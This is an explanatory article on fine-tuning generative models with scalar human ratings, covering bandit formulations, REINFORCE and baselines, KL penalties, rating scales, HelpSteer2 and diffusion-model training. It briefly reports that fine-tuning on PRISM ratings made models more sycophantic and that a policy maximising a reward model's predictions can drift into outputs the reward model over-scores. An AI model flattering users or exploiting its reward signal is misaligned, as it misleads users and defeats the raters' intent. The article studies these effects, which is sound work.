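# Scalar human ratings as rewards for fine-tuning generative models

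## Ratings, rewards and fine-tuning

A generative model produces text, images or translations in response to a prompt. One way to improve such a model is to have people score its outputs, then train it to make the kinds of output that score well more likely. Each score is a scalar, a single number such as 4 out of 5, and serves as the reward that the training procedure tries to raise. This is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data.

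Scores are attractive because they are quick and cheap to collect. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that a bilingual reader can judge a translation much faster than a translator can write one. A website can also collect scores from its own users for almost nothing. But a developer can learn from a score only how good the output was, not where its faults are or what a better output would look like.

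### From one score to a changed model

Nguyen and colleagues reproduce a Facebook screen that shows the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt", the machine translation "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", and a row of five stars. The German sentence is the prompt and the English one is the output. The model can produce different translations of the same prompt. It builds a translation token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the complete translation. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt.

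Suppose the model gives a good translation a probability of 30%, a clumsy one 50% and a wrong one 20%. It produces the good one, and a reader gives it four stars. Because the other two are not rated, researchers treat the setting as a bandit problem, in which each output is one action that receives one reward. The simplest training rule subtracts an average score, say 3.5, from the four stars and uses the difference, +0.5, to weight a small change to the model's parameters that makes this translation more probable. Two stars would have given a weight of −1.5 and made the translation less probable. Each rating changes the model very little, so it takes thousands to have a substantial effect.

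People cannot score outputs as fast as fine-tuning produces them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million outputs in a fine-tuning run but had only 60,000 human judgements for their summarisation models. Most developers therefore use the human judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores of outputs that no person has seen. When the judgements are ratings, this is ordinary regression, in which the developer adjusts the reward model to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. In the example, the reward model might predict a 3 for the clumsy translation and a 2 for the wrong one.

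A reward model is reliable only for outputs that resemble those it learned from, so a policy trained only to maximize predicted reward can drift into outputs that the reward model scores too highly. To prevent this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this round of fine-tuning, called the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. A coefficient, usually written β, sets the strength of the penalty. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. Its probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by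 the exponential of the output's reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 4, 3 and 2 and β equal to 1, the good translation rises from 30% to 59%, the clumsy one falls from 50% to 36%, and the wrong one falls from 20% to 5%. With β equal to 4, the good translation reaches only 37%, and the clumsy one is still the most likely output at 48%.

The KL penalty can also preserve qualities that raters were not asked to judge. Ziegler and colleagues had people rate only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

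### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

A rating is an absolute score that one person gives to one output seen by itself. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Comparisons contain no numbers, so a developer who wants a reward from them needs some rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which makes the chance of preferring output A to output B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

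P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by one point, the higher-reward output has a 73% chance, and if they differ by two points, it has an 88% chance. Training chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the difference in rewards to the difference in Elo points between two chess players, which estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

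Only the difference in rewards enters the formula. Adding ten points to both outputs' rewards therefore changes nothing, and a comparison cannot distinguish two excellent answers from two poor ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *HelpSteer2* that rewards learned from comparisons are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. Ratings do indicate an absolute level of quality. If one person gives a poem 4 and an answer about tax 2, the two numbers are at least meant to lie on the same scale.

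### The forms that ratings take

The simplest rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down, a single bit. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert points to up and down votes in the research demos of the institute Ai2 and in many other products.

Five-point scales are the most familiar. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi et al., 2018) describes an eBay interface that showed shoppers five stars and asked them to rate the translation when they hovered over a translated product title. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), raters chose among five labelled points, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026), two PhD researchers rated how much they liked ideas for research projects on a scale centred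 on zero, from −2 to 2.

Some developers ask for several ratings per output. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, at least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These scores differ widely in how informative they are about overall quality. The correlation with helpfulness is 0.94 for correctness but 0.06 for verbosity. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room to tell responses apart.

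Sliders collect fine-grained ratings. In the PRISM project, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses by placing a marker between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that they would not anchor on particular values (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Not all of the extra resolution is meaningful, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) suggests requiring a margin of 5 to 10 points before counting one response as better than another.

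In practice, raters often see more than one output for the same prompt. HelpSteer2's annotators scored two responses to each prompt one after the other, because the developers found that this produced better calibrated scores. PRISM's participants scored up to four responses to their opening prompt, and the researchers in *TIGER* saw several candidate ideas for each request. These scores are absolute in form, but comparison probably influences them. The term "Likert scale" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a 1-to-5 score for one output or, as in some of Lambert's examples, a graded comparison running from "A much better" to "B much better".

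### Human ratings and AI judges

Many training systems now get their scores from another language model prompted to act as a judge. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey by Wu (2025), classifies such judges as automated feedback, along with fixed rules and tools such as compilers, rather than as human feedback. The distinction matters because an AI judge's output can look exactly like a human rating.

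*TIGER* directly compares reward models trained on human ratings with ones trained on language models' ratings. Three language models scored the same 2,000 ideas as the two PhD researchers, from 0 to 100 on several qualities, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each scorer's ratings. The one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered 92% of idea pairs as Haiku did, but only 54% and 46% as the two researchers did, which is about what guessing would achieve. The one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings agreed with the researchers more often, on 67% and 62% of pairs. A reward model trained on either researcher's ratings agreed with the other researcher on 75%. Two people are a small sample, and the reward models trained on human ratings did not receive the literature reviews that the others did, but the difference in agreement with the researchers is large.

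Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each of their participants. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots, but their agreement with individual judgements was far below real people's agreement with themselves. AI judges are also sensitive to the rating scale itself. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that, in tests of five models, altering only the scale's format, range or sign moved normalised scores by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts into a different category. A score from an AI judge is best treated as a different measurement from a human rating. A reward model's scores fall between the two, because a machine produces them after learning from human ratings.

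### How the method developed

Learning from a person's scalar feedback is older than today's language models. Knox and Stone (2008) tested an early and influential system, TAMER, on the game Tetris. A human trainer watched the program play and sent positive or negative signals. The program described each possible move by how it would change a list of board features, predicted the trainer's reward as a weighted sum of those changes, and played the move with the highest prediction. When a signal arrived, the program adjusted each feature's weight in proportion to the prediction error and to the change in that feature. It treated silence as no feedback rather than as a score of zero. It chose moves only for their immediate reward, on the assumption that the trainer had already considered their long-term effects.

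By its third game, the program cleared about 66 lines. Of four self-taught programs that Knox and Stone list for comparison, three had cleared none at that stage and one had cleared five. Three of the four eventually did much better, with the best clearing more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games, while the other peaked at 50. Human feedback mainly made learning faster. Knox and Stone also warned that people reward inconsistently, because trainers expect more as the player improves and so reward the same move less.

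Researchers first used ratings as rewards for generative models in machine translation. In 2017 Nguyen and colleagues improved a translation system with simulated ratings, which they made coarse, noisy and skewed to resemble those of real people. A year later, Kreutzer and colleagues trained on about 148,000 real ratings from eBay, for 69,412 product titles, and got no significant improvement. Also in 2018, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler did improve a system, using ratings that 16 people gave to just 800 translations in a controlled study.

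By then the field was already turning to comparisons. Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour by a simulated robot or game player, because in some domains people found this easier than giving a number. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models, asking people to pick the best of four texts, and it later became standard for training chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Lambert, almost everyone now trains on pairwise data and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

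Ratings are still used in training, though. The image generator that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* learned from reward models fitted to scores on a five-point scale. Its developers also tried comparisons but preferred the results from scores. *TIGER* used each PhD researcher's ratings to adapt a small language model to that researcher's taste. The researchers chose the model's ideas over those of the older and larger GPT-4.1 in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, which is encouraging but close to what chance could produce. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues converted 68,371 slider ratings into pairs of preferred and rejected responses and fine-tuned on those pairs, which discarded the size of each score. Participants preferred the resulting models to the generic one, but fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic.

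### Three assumptions

Using a rating as a reward requires assuming that raters are consistent, so that apart from random error that averages out, an output gets the same score from the same person on another day and from a different person on the same day. It also requires assuming that the steps of the scale are equal, so that an improvement from 2 to 3 counts as much as one from 4 to 5. Much of the mathematical theory also assumes, as in TAMER's Tetris player, that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and the output. Learning what people want then means finding the weights.

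## Each output as one action with one reward

All three assumptions concern the reward in a contextual bandit, the decision problem researchers use to describe fine-tuning from ratings. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines pulls one arm and sees what that machine pays, but not what the others would have paid. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets information before each pull, and the best arm depends on that information.

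In fine-tuning, the prompt is the context, a complete output is the action, the rating is the reward, and the generative model is the policy. Gupta (2025) points out in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* that recommender systems have the same structure. There, the context is what the site knows about the user, the action is the recommended item, and the reward is a click or purchase.

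Only outputs shown to the user can receive a rating. Kreutzer and colleagues note that a user judges the one translation on the screen and cannot be expected to rate alternatives. A two-star rating for a clumsy translation therefore doesn't indicate whether a different translation would have received one star or five.

The bandit description is exact only if the rating depends solely on the prompt and the output, apart from random noise, and the output does not affect which prompt comes next.

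### Complete outputs or single tokens

Full reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions in which each action changes the situation for the next. Its standard formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward at each step. A chess move may earn no immediate reward but lead to a win twenty moves later, so the learner has to work out which earlier moves contributed to the win.

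A language model fits this description too, since it writes one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. But Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give two reasons why treating each token as a separate action adds little. First, the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token, so the model has nothing to learn about how its surroundings react. Second, the score arrives only after the last token. The problem therefore reduces to a prompt and a single action, the whole output, after which the episode ends. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) adds that developers set the discount factor to 1, so a reward at the end counts in full for the first token.

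*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues against this view because a bandit policy goes straight from prompt to sentence and leaves out how the model builds the sentence. It defines rewards for individual tokens instead, which could single out the one wrong word in an otherwise good translation. However, a star rating does not show where the error is, so a developer who has only ratings must infer the token rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many programs mix the two approaches, using one reward for the whole output but applying the KL penalty token by token.

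### The gradient from one rating

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average rating that the policy's outputs would receive. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of output y and r(y) its rating. The expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

The developer changes the model's parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇J, in which J rises fastest. The ratings do not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

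∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Computing this sum would take a rating for every possible output. The way round the problem is the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which follows from the rule for differentiating a logarithm. Substituting it gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

Each term now has the weight π(y), so the sum is an average over outputs that the policy produces. The developer can estimate this average by sampling one output, collecting its rating and computing r(y) ∇log π(y). This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams published in 1992. It is unbiased, meaning a single estimate may be far off but the average of many approaches the true gradient.

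A single estimate can be far from the true gradient. Suppose outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and would receive ratings of 2, 3 and 5, and the policy has one adjustable number per output and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The true gradient for C's number is 0.42. The estimate is −0.4 if the policy produces A, −0.6 if it produces B, and 4.0 if it produces C. These estimates average 0.42, but their variance is 3.21. Because every rating is positive, each update also raises the probability of the output the policy has just produced, even if it is A. A becomes less likely on average only because B and C receive larger increases when they are produced.

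The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the rating and use (r(y) − b) ∇log π(y). The subtracted part has an average of zero:

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so changing the parameters cannot alter their sum. The argument holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled output, even if b varies by prompt. Setting b to the expected rating of 2.9 changes the three estimates for C to 0.18, −0.02 and 1.68. Their average is still 0.42, but the variance falls to 0.40, an eighth of what it was. A baseline helps by making the multipliers small, and a bad choice such as b = 10 would instead raise the variance to 4.89.

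The simplest practical baseline is a running average of all past rewards. It works even with only one rated output per prompt, but it doesn't account for some prompts being harder than others. Ahmadian and colleagues recommend a leave-one-out baseline, in which the model produces several outputs for the same prompt and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If the model produced A, B and C once each, their weights would be −2, −0.5 and +2.5. This method needs several scores per prompt, which are easy to get from a reward model but not available from a passing website user.

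For a text, log π(y) is a sum over tokens, and plain REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by the same number. A method that treats each token as a separate action can instead train a second network to predict the final reward from the unfinished text, which gives each token its own baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training chatbots, can also partly replace the actual reward with these predictions, which lowers variance but introduces bias where the predictions are wrong.

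Ahmadian and colleagues compared these approaches on two language models of about seven billion parameters. The more weight PPO gave to the predictions, the lower the reward it reached. They then had GPT-4 judge the trained models' texts against reference texts.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output as action, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
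| Whole output as action, leave-one-out baseline (4 outputs) | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Tokens as actions, learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| Tokens as actions, PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The first and third rows are close, so modelling the unfinished texts didn't help. PPO's poor result in the last column is weaker evidence, because its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for running-average REINFORCE, which suggests that the run had gone wrong. The reward models in this experiment were trained on pairwise comparisons. Adding artificial noise to the rewards hurt the leave-one-out method less than one that trained only on the top-scoring output of each group, but random noise does less harm than real raters' errors.

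### The KL-penalised objective and its solution

With the KL penalty included, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for output y. The solution takes only a few lines of algebra. The two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The quantities π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, produces a proper probability distribution:

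q(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖q), where KL(π‖q) is the KL divergence of the policy π from q. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the policy equals q, so the best policy is q.

In this example, the reference model gives A, B and C the same probabilities as before, and β = 1. The unnormalised values are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69, 0.3 × e³ ≈ 6.03 and 0.2 × e⁵ ≈ 29.68. Dividing each by their total, 39.40, gives the first column of new probabilities below. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the same ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

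| Output | Reference probability | Rating | New probability | Rescaled rating | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.32 |

On the original scale, the new policy has an average rating of 4.41 and a penalty of 0.74, for a net score of 3.67. The unchanged reference model would score 2.90, with no penalty. A policy that always produced C would have the full average rating of 5 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 3.39.

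### Shifting and stretching the ratings

Adding a constant c to every rating for a prompt multiplies each unnormalised value by e^(c/β). It multiplies their total by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the best policy stays exactly as it was. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 would lead to the same probabilities as 2, 3 and 5. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, build a training method on this fact. Solving the formula for the reward gives

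r(y) = β log(q(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, but it is the same for every output to a given prompt. Subtracting each side's average over a group of those outputs therefore removes Z and leaves a target the model can learn to match.

The result makes the advantage of ratings over comparisons smaller than it seemed, because the best policy for a given prompt depends on the gaps between ratings, not on their absolute level. A single comparison still does not measure those gaps.

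Stretching the scale does change the policy. The rescaled ratings in the table come from subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The subtraction has no effect. The division has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 4, and it is enough to make A the most likely output again, although the raters' opinions have not changed. The reason is clearest in the odds between two outputs:

q(C) / q(A) = (π₀(C) / π₀(A)) × e^((r(C) − r(A))/β)

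On the original scale, C scores 3 points higher than A, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of C over A by about 20. On the new scale, the difference is 0.75, and the odds only double. With β = 1, a five-point scale can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55, while a scale from 0 to 1 allows at most 2.7. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. Changing β can compensate for a rescaling that multiplies every gap by the same factor, but not for one that widens the gap between 4 and 5 and leaves the gap between 2 and 3 unchanged.

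Many developers remove the rewards' scale altogether. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average reward of a prompt's outputs from each reward, then divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number therefore has no effect, but a trivial difference on one prompt can affect the model as much as a large difference on another. For example, scores of 1, 3 and 5 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. For this reason, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, subtract the group average but do not divide.

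### Too many outputs to try

A textbook bandit has a modest number of arms, and the learner can try each one many times. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues report for Llama 3, could write more than 10^100 different 20-token texts. They point out that calculating the best policy exactly requires knowing all the available actions. Developers instead approach it through gradient steps, often by subtracting the penalty from the reward and applying REINFORCE to r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

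Earlier researchers had found that REINFORCE failed with so many actions. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute those failures to models with random or weak starting parameters. A pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs are at all likely.

The model uses the same parameters for every output, so a rating for one output also changes the probabilities of others. This can help the model improve on prompts where it never succeeds at first. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes an image generator that never managed "a dolphin riding a bike" before fine-tuning. Trained on that prompt alone, it would have had no successes to learn from and would probably never have improved. It did improve, because it also learned from prompts with other animals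 and activities. Ratings can make a good output more common only if the model sometimes produces it or something related, so choosing which outputs to have rated is a separate problem.

### Conversations and changing standards

The argument for treating a text as one action assumed that the model's last token determines each new state. In a conversation, the next state also includes the user's reply, which the model influences but does not determine. Suppose a chatbot can answer a vague request immediately, for a rating of 4, or ask a clarifying question, for a rating of 3. If its next reply is rated 2 after the immediate answer but 5 after the question, asking the question earns the higher total, 8 rather than 6. A bandit method that treats each reply as a separate action, with the conversation so far as its prompt, would learn to answer immediately.

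Raters could avoid this by judging each reply for its later effects, as Knox and Stone assumed their Tetris trainers did. Another option is to collect one rating for the whole conversation. REINFORCE remains valid in that case because the probability of a user's reply, given the conversation so far, does not depend on the model's parameters and so drops out of the gradient. But the same rating then applies to every turn, including turns that did not affect it, which makes the gradient estimate noisier.

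Raters' standards can also change over time, but bandit theory usually assumes a fixed reward function plus independent noise. For example, *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) models an individual rater's absolute scores as a linear function with fixed weights, plus errors drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Averaging many ratings reduces errors of that kind, but it doesn't remove the effect of a gradual change in the rater's standards.

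Suppose the rater in the earlier example scores A and B, becomes one point stricter, and then gives C a 4 instead of a 5. C's probability under the best policy falls from 0.75 to 0.53, although C is as good as before. If the rater had been one point stricter with all three outputs, the probabilities would not have changed. The standard therefore has to be the same for all of a prompt's outputs, which is hard to guarantee if different people score them or the same person scores them weeks apart.

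### An image as one action or many

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, for example in 50 steps. People rate only the finished image. A developer can treat that image as a single action or each denoising step as an action.

For text, the two views give the same basic gradient, but for diffusion models the choice matters in practice because REINFORCE needs the probability of the action. The probability of a finished image is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence of intermediate images that could lead to it, and there are too many sequences to add up. The probability of a single step is easy to calculate if the model adds randomness at each step, because the next image then follows a bell-shaped distribution around the model's prediction.

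Black and colleagues compared the two approaches on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their per-step version, the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward is zero until the last step. In the one-action version, the model generates images and then repeats its ordinary training on them, with more weight on those that scored well. They tested three rewards. One came from a predictor of beauty fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other two were based on file size. The per-step version reached higher rewards on all three.

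The researchers attributed this to the one-action version's reliance on an approximate probability for the finished image. But the versions they compared also differed in how they weighted images. The one-action version's weights were never negative, so a poorly rated image could be given little weight but could not directly make the model less likely to produce that image, as a rating below the baseline does in REINFORCE.

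Later one-action methods use bad images as well. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the finished images and their rewards. It adds fresh noise to each image and trains the model on the usual task of removing it, with the reward determining how strongly the model moves towards or away from the image. The model collapsed when trained on the good images alone. With both kinds, the method was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, a leading per-step method. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right colours and positions, it raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in under 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

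Choi and colleagues then varied the parts of such methods separately and found that how they estimated an image's probability mattered much more than the training objective. The better estimate used only the finished image. It adds noise to that image and measures how accurately the model can remove it, with a small error indicating a high probability. Their best method reached 0.95 on GenEval in 90 hours of GPU time and was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. Part of the gain arises because a one-action method can generate images by any procedure, in as few as ten steps, while per-step methods must store every intermediate image and use a slow, randomised procedure.

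Per-step methods usually have no information about which steps made an image good, though they might still be worth the extra resources if they did. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) points out that these methods usually give every step an equal share of the final reward, which hides each step's contribution.

The choice of algorithm also matters within the per-step approach, and the results for language models do not carry over. Gupta found that PPO outperformed REINFORCE with a baseline when training Stable Diffusion 2, scoring 0.68 against 0.64 for getting colours right. PPO can reuse images from a slightly older version of the policy, whereas REINFORCE has to discard them after one update. Combining PPO with a leave-one-out baseline over four images per prompt raised the score to 0.79 but required generating more images.

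One-action methods are faster, but they can damage a model more quickly. Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text. DiffusionNFT raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97, but the images' score on ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached 0.92 for accuracy and 0.95 on ImageReward. Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to the way methods like DiffusionNFT keep updating the reference model towards the current policy, so that it constrains the policy less and less. Their own method also treats the image as one action but adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. It reached an accuracy of 0.92 and kept the ImageReward score at 0.87. The rewards in these GenEval and text-rendering tests came from software that checks objects or reads text, whereas human ratings are noisier and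 leave more room for such damage.

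## Training a model on collected ratings

The REINFORCE estimator needs ratings of outputs produced by the current policy. Developers usually have a stored set of prompts, outputs and ratings instead, and the outputs often come from an older or different model. They can fit a reward model to the ratings and then optimise the policy against its predictions, or they can update the policy directly on the rated outputs.

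### Fitting a reward model by squared error

A reward model for text is typically a language model with a new final layer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added a linear layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of a response into five numbers, one for each rated attribute. They trained the model to predict the annotators' scores by minimizing squared error.

When several people rate the same output, a reward model trained to minimize squared error estimates the mean of their ratings. For ratings of 1, 1 and 4, the mean is 2, which nobody gave. The estimate does not show how much the raters disagreed. Taking a mean also treats the steps of the scale as equal.

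Unlike training on comparisons, training with squared error also determines the level of the rewards, because adding a constant to every prediction for a prompt would increase the error.

### The HelpSteer2 ratings

More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. The developers removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because they did not expect the annotators to be able to judge them. Each remaining prompt got two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the responses.

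If the first three annotators' helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it, and the developers kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. They then dropped any prompt where either response's helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. The company that supplied the annotators also discarded the work of people who consistently disagreed with the rest. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

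Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428. Part of the rise is automatic, because deleting the most discordant scores raises agreement whether or not the remaining ones are more accurate. The developers acknowledge that some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which is partly why they set the threshold at 2 points. Their reward model still learned little about responses people disagree about.

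The reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The same base model scored 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had ratings of the same five attributes but only one annotator per response. HelpSteer also had weaker responses and a narrower range of prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of extra annotators.

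### From five scores to one reward

Most policy training needs a single number. Wang and colleagues combined three of the five predicted scores:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The developers gave complexity and verbosity no weight. A response with scores of 4, 3 and 4 gets a reward of 6.8, and one with 3, 4 and 4 gets 6.95, so the more correct response gets the higher reward even though it is less helpful. The developers chose the weights that best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench's prompts, so the weights depended on comparisons even though the individual scores came from absolute ratings.

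For PPO training, rewards were normalized by subtracting the mean reward of the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty.

They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse outputs without a reward model. They treated the response with the higher helpfulness score as the better one and discarded ties, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 pairs, so almost 30% of the training prompts went unused. An iterative version continued training on new responses, which the reward model scored and sorted into pairs.

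SteerLM uses the scores separately instead of combining them into a weighted sum. The reward model labels a set of conversations with predicted scores, and the language model learns to write each response given the prompt and those scores. A developer can then request a response with, for example, 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. SteerLM 2.0 adds a training stage that makes the responses match the requested scores more closely.

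| Training method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2% | 39.9% |
| DPO | 8.04 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.2% | 42.5% |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 39.1% |

No method scores best on every benchmark, and many of the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are within the margin of error. PPO's four-point drop on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy, is less likely to be noise. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy drifted on multiple-choice questions because HelpSteer2 has too few of them among its prompts.

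### Learning directly from logs

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, advise against updating a live model on each user's rating, because some users are malicious and a misread signal can quickly make the model worse. Companies therefore store the ratings and train later. By then the policy may differ from the logging policy, which produced the rated outputs. If so, plain REINFORCE would estimate the gradient incorrectly, because it assumes that the outputs were sampled from the current policy.

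Importance weighting corrects the proportions. If μ(y) is the logging policy's probability for output y, the expected reward of a new policy π is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ μ(y) × (π(y) / μ(y)) × r(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's outputs, so a developer can estimate it by multiplying each logged rating by π(y)/μ(y) and averaging the results. The earlier outputs A, B and C have ratings of 2, 3 and 5 and logging probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A typical log of 100 outputs therefore contains 50 As, 30 Bs and 20 Cs, with an average rating of 2.9. If a new policy has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the weights are 0.2, 0.67 and 3.5. The weighted average is 4.3, which equals the new policy's expected rating.

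This works only if the logging policy had some chance of producing every output that the new policy might produce. Commercial systems usually break this condition by showing only their most probable output, to avoid giving users inferior ones. If that output is A, then μ(A) is 1 and the other two probabilities are 0. The estimate becomes 2π(A), while the true expected reward is 2π(A) + 3π(B) + 5π(C). Reweighting cannot restore the missing terms, even with a longer log of the same kind, because the log contains no Bs or Cs to weight. Maximising the estimate leads to π(A) = 1, a policy that always produces the worst of the three outputs.

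Kreutzer and colleagues cite impossibility results from 2008 and 2010 for learning without exploration, but they also explain why the problem can be less severe for language. Outputs to different prompts share words, so a model can learn from many prompts which words suit which contexts. The simplest objective for learning from a log averages r(y)π(y), an output's rating times the model's probability of producing it, over the logged outputs. With ratings from 0 to 1, however, this objective is highest when every logged output rated above zero has a probability of 1, so training pushes up the probability of even an output rated 0.1.

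One remedy is to divide the objective by the average probability of the logged outputs. Suppose the log has two outputs to different prompts, rated 1 and 0.1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 1 and 0.5. Raising the second probability to 1 increases the original objective from 0.525 to 0.55 but lowers the normalised one from 0.70 to 0.55. But dividing this way compares ratings across prompts, so it can discourage the best available answer to a hard prompt.

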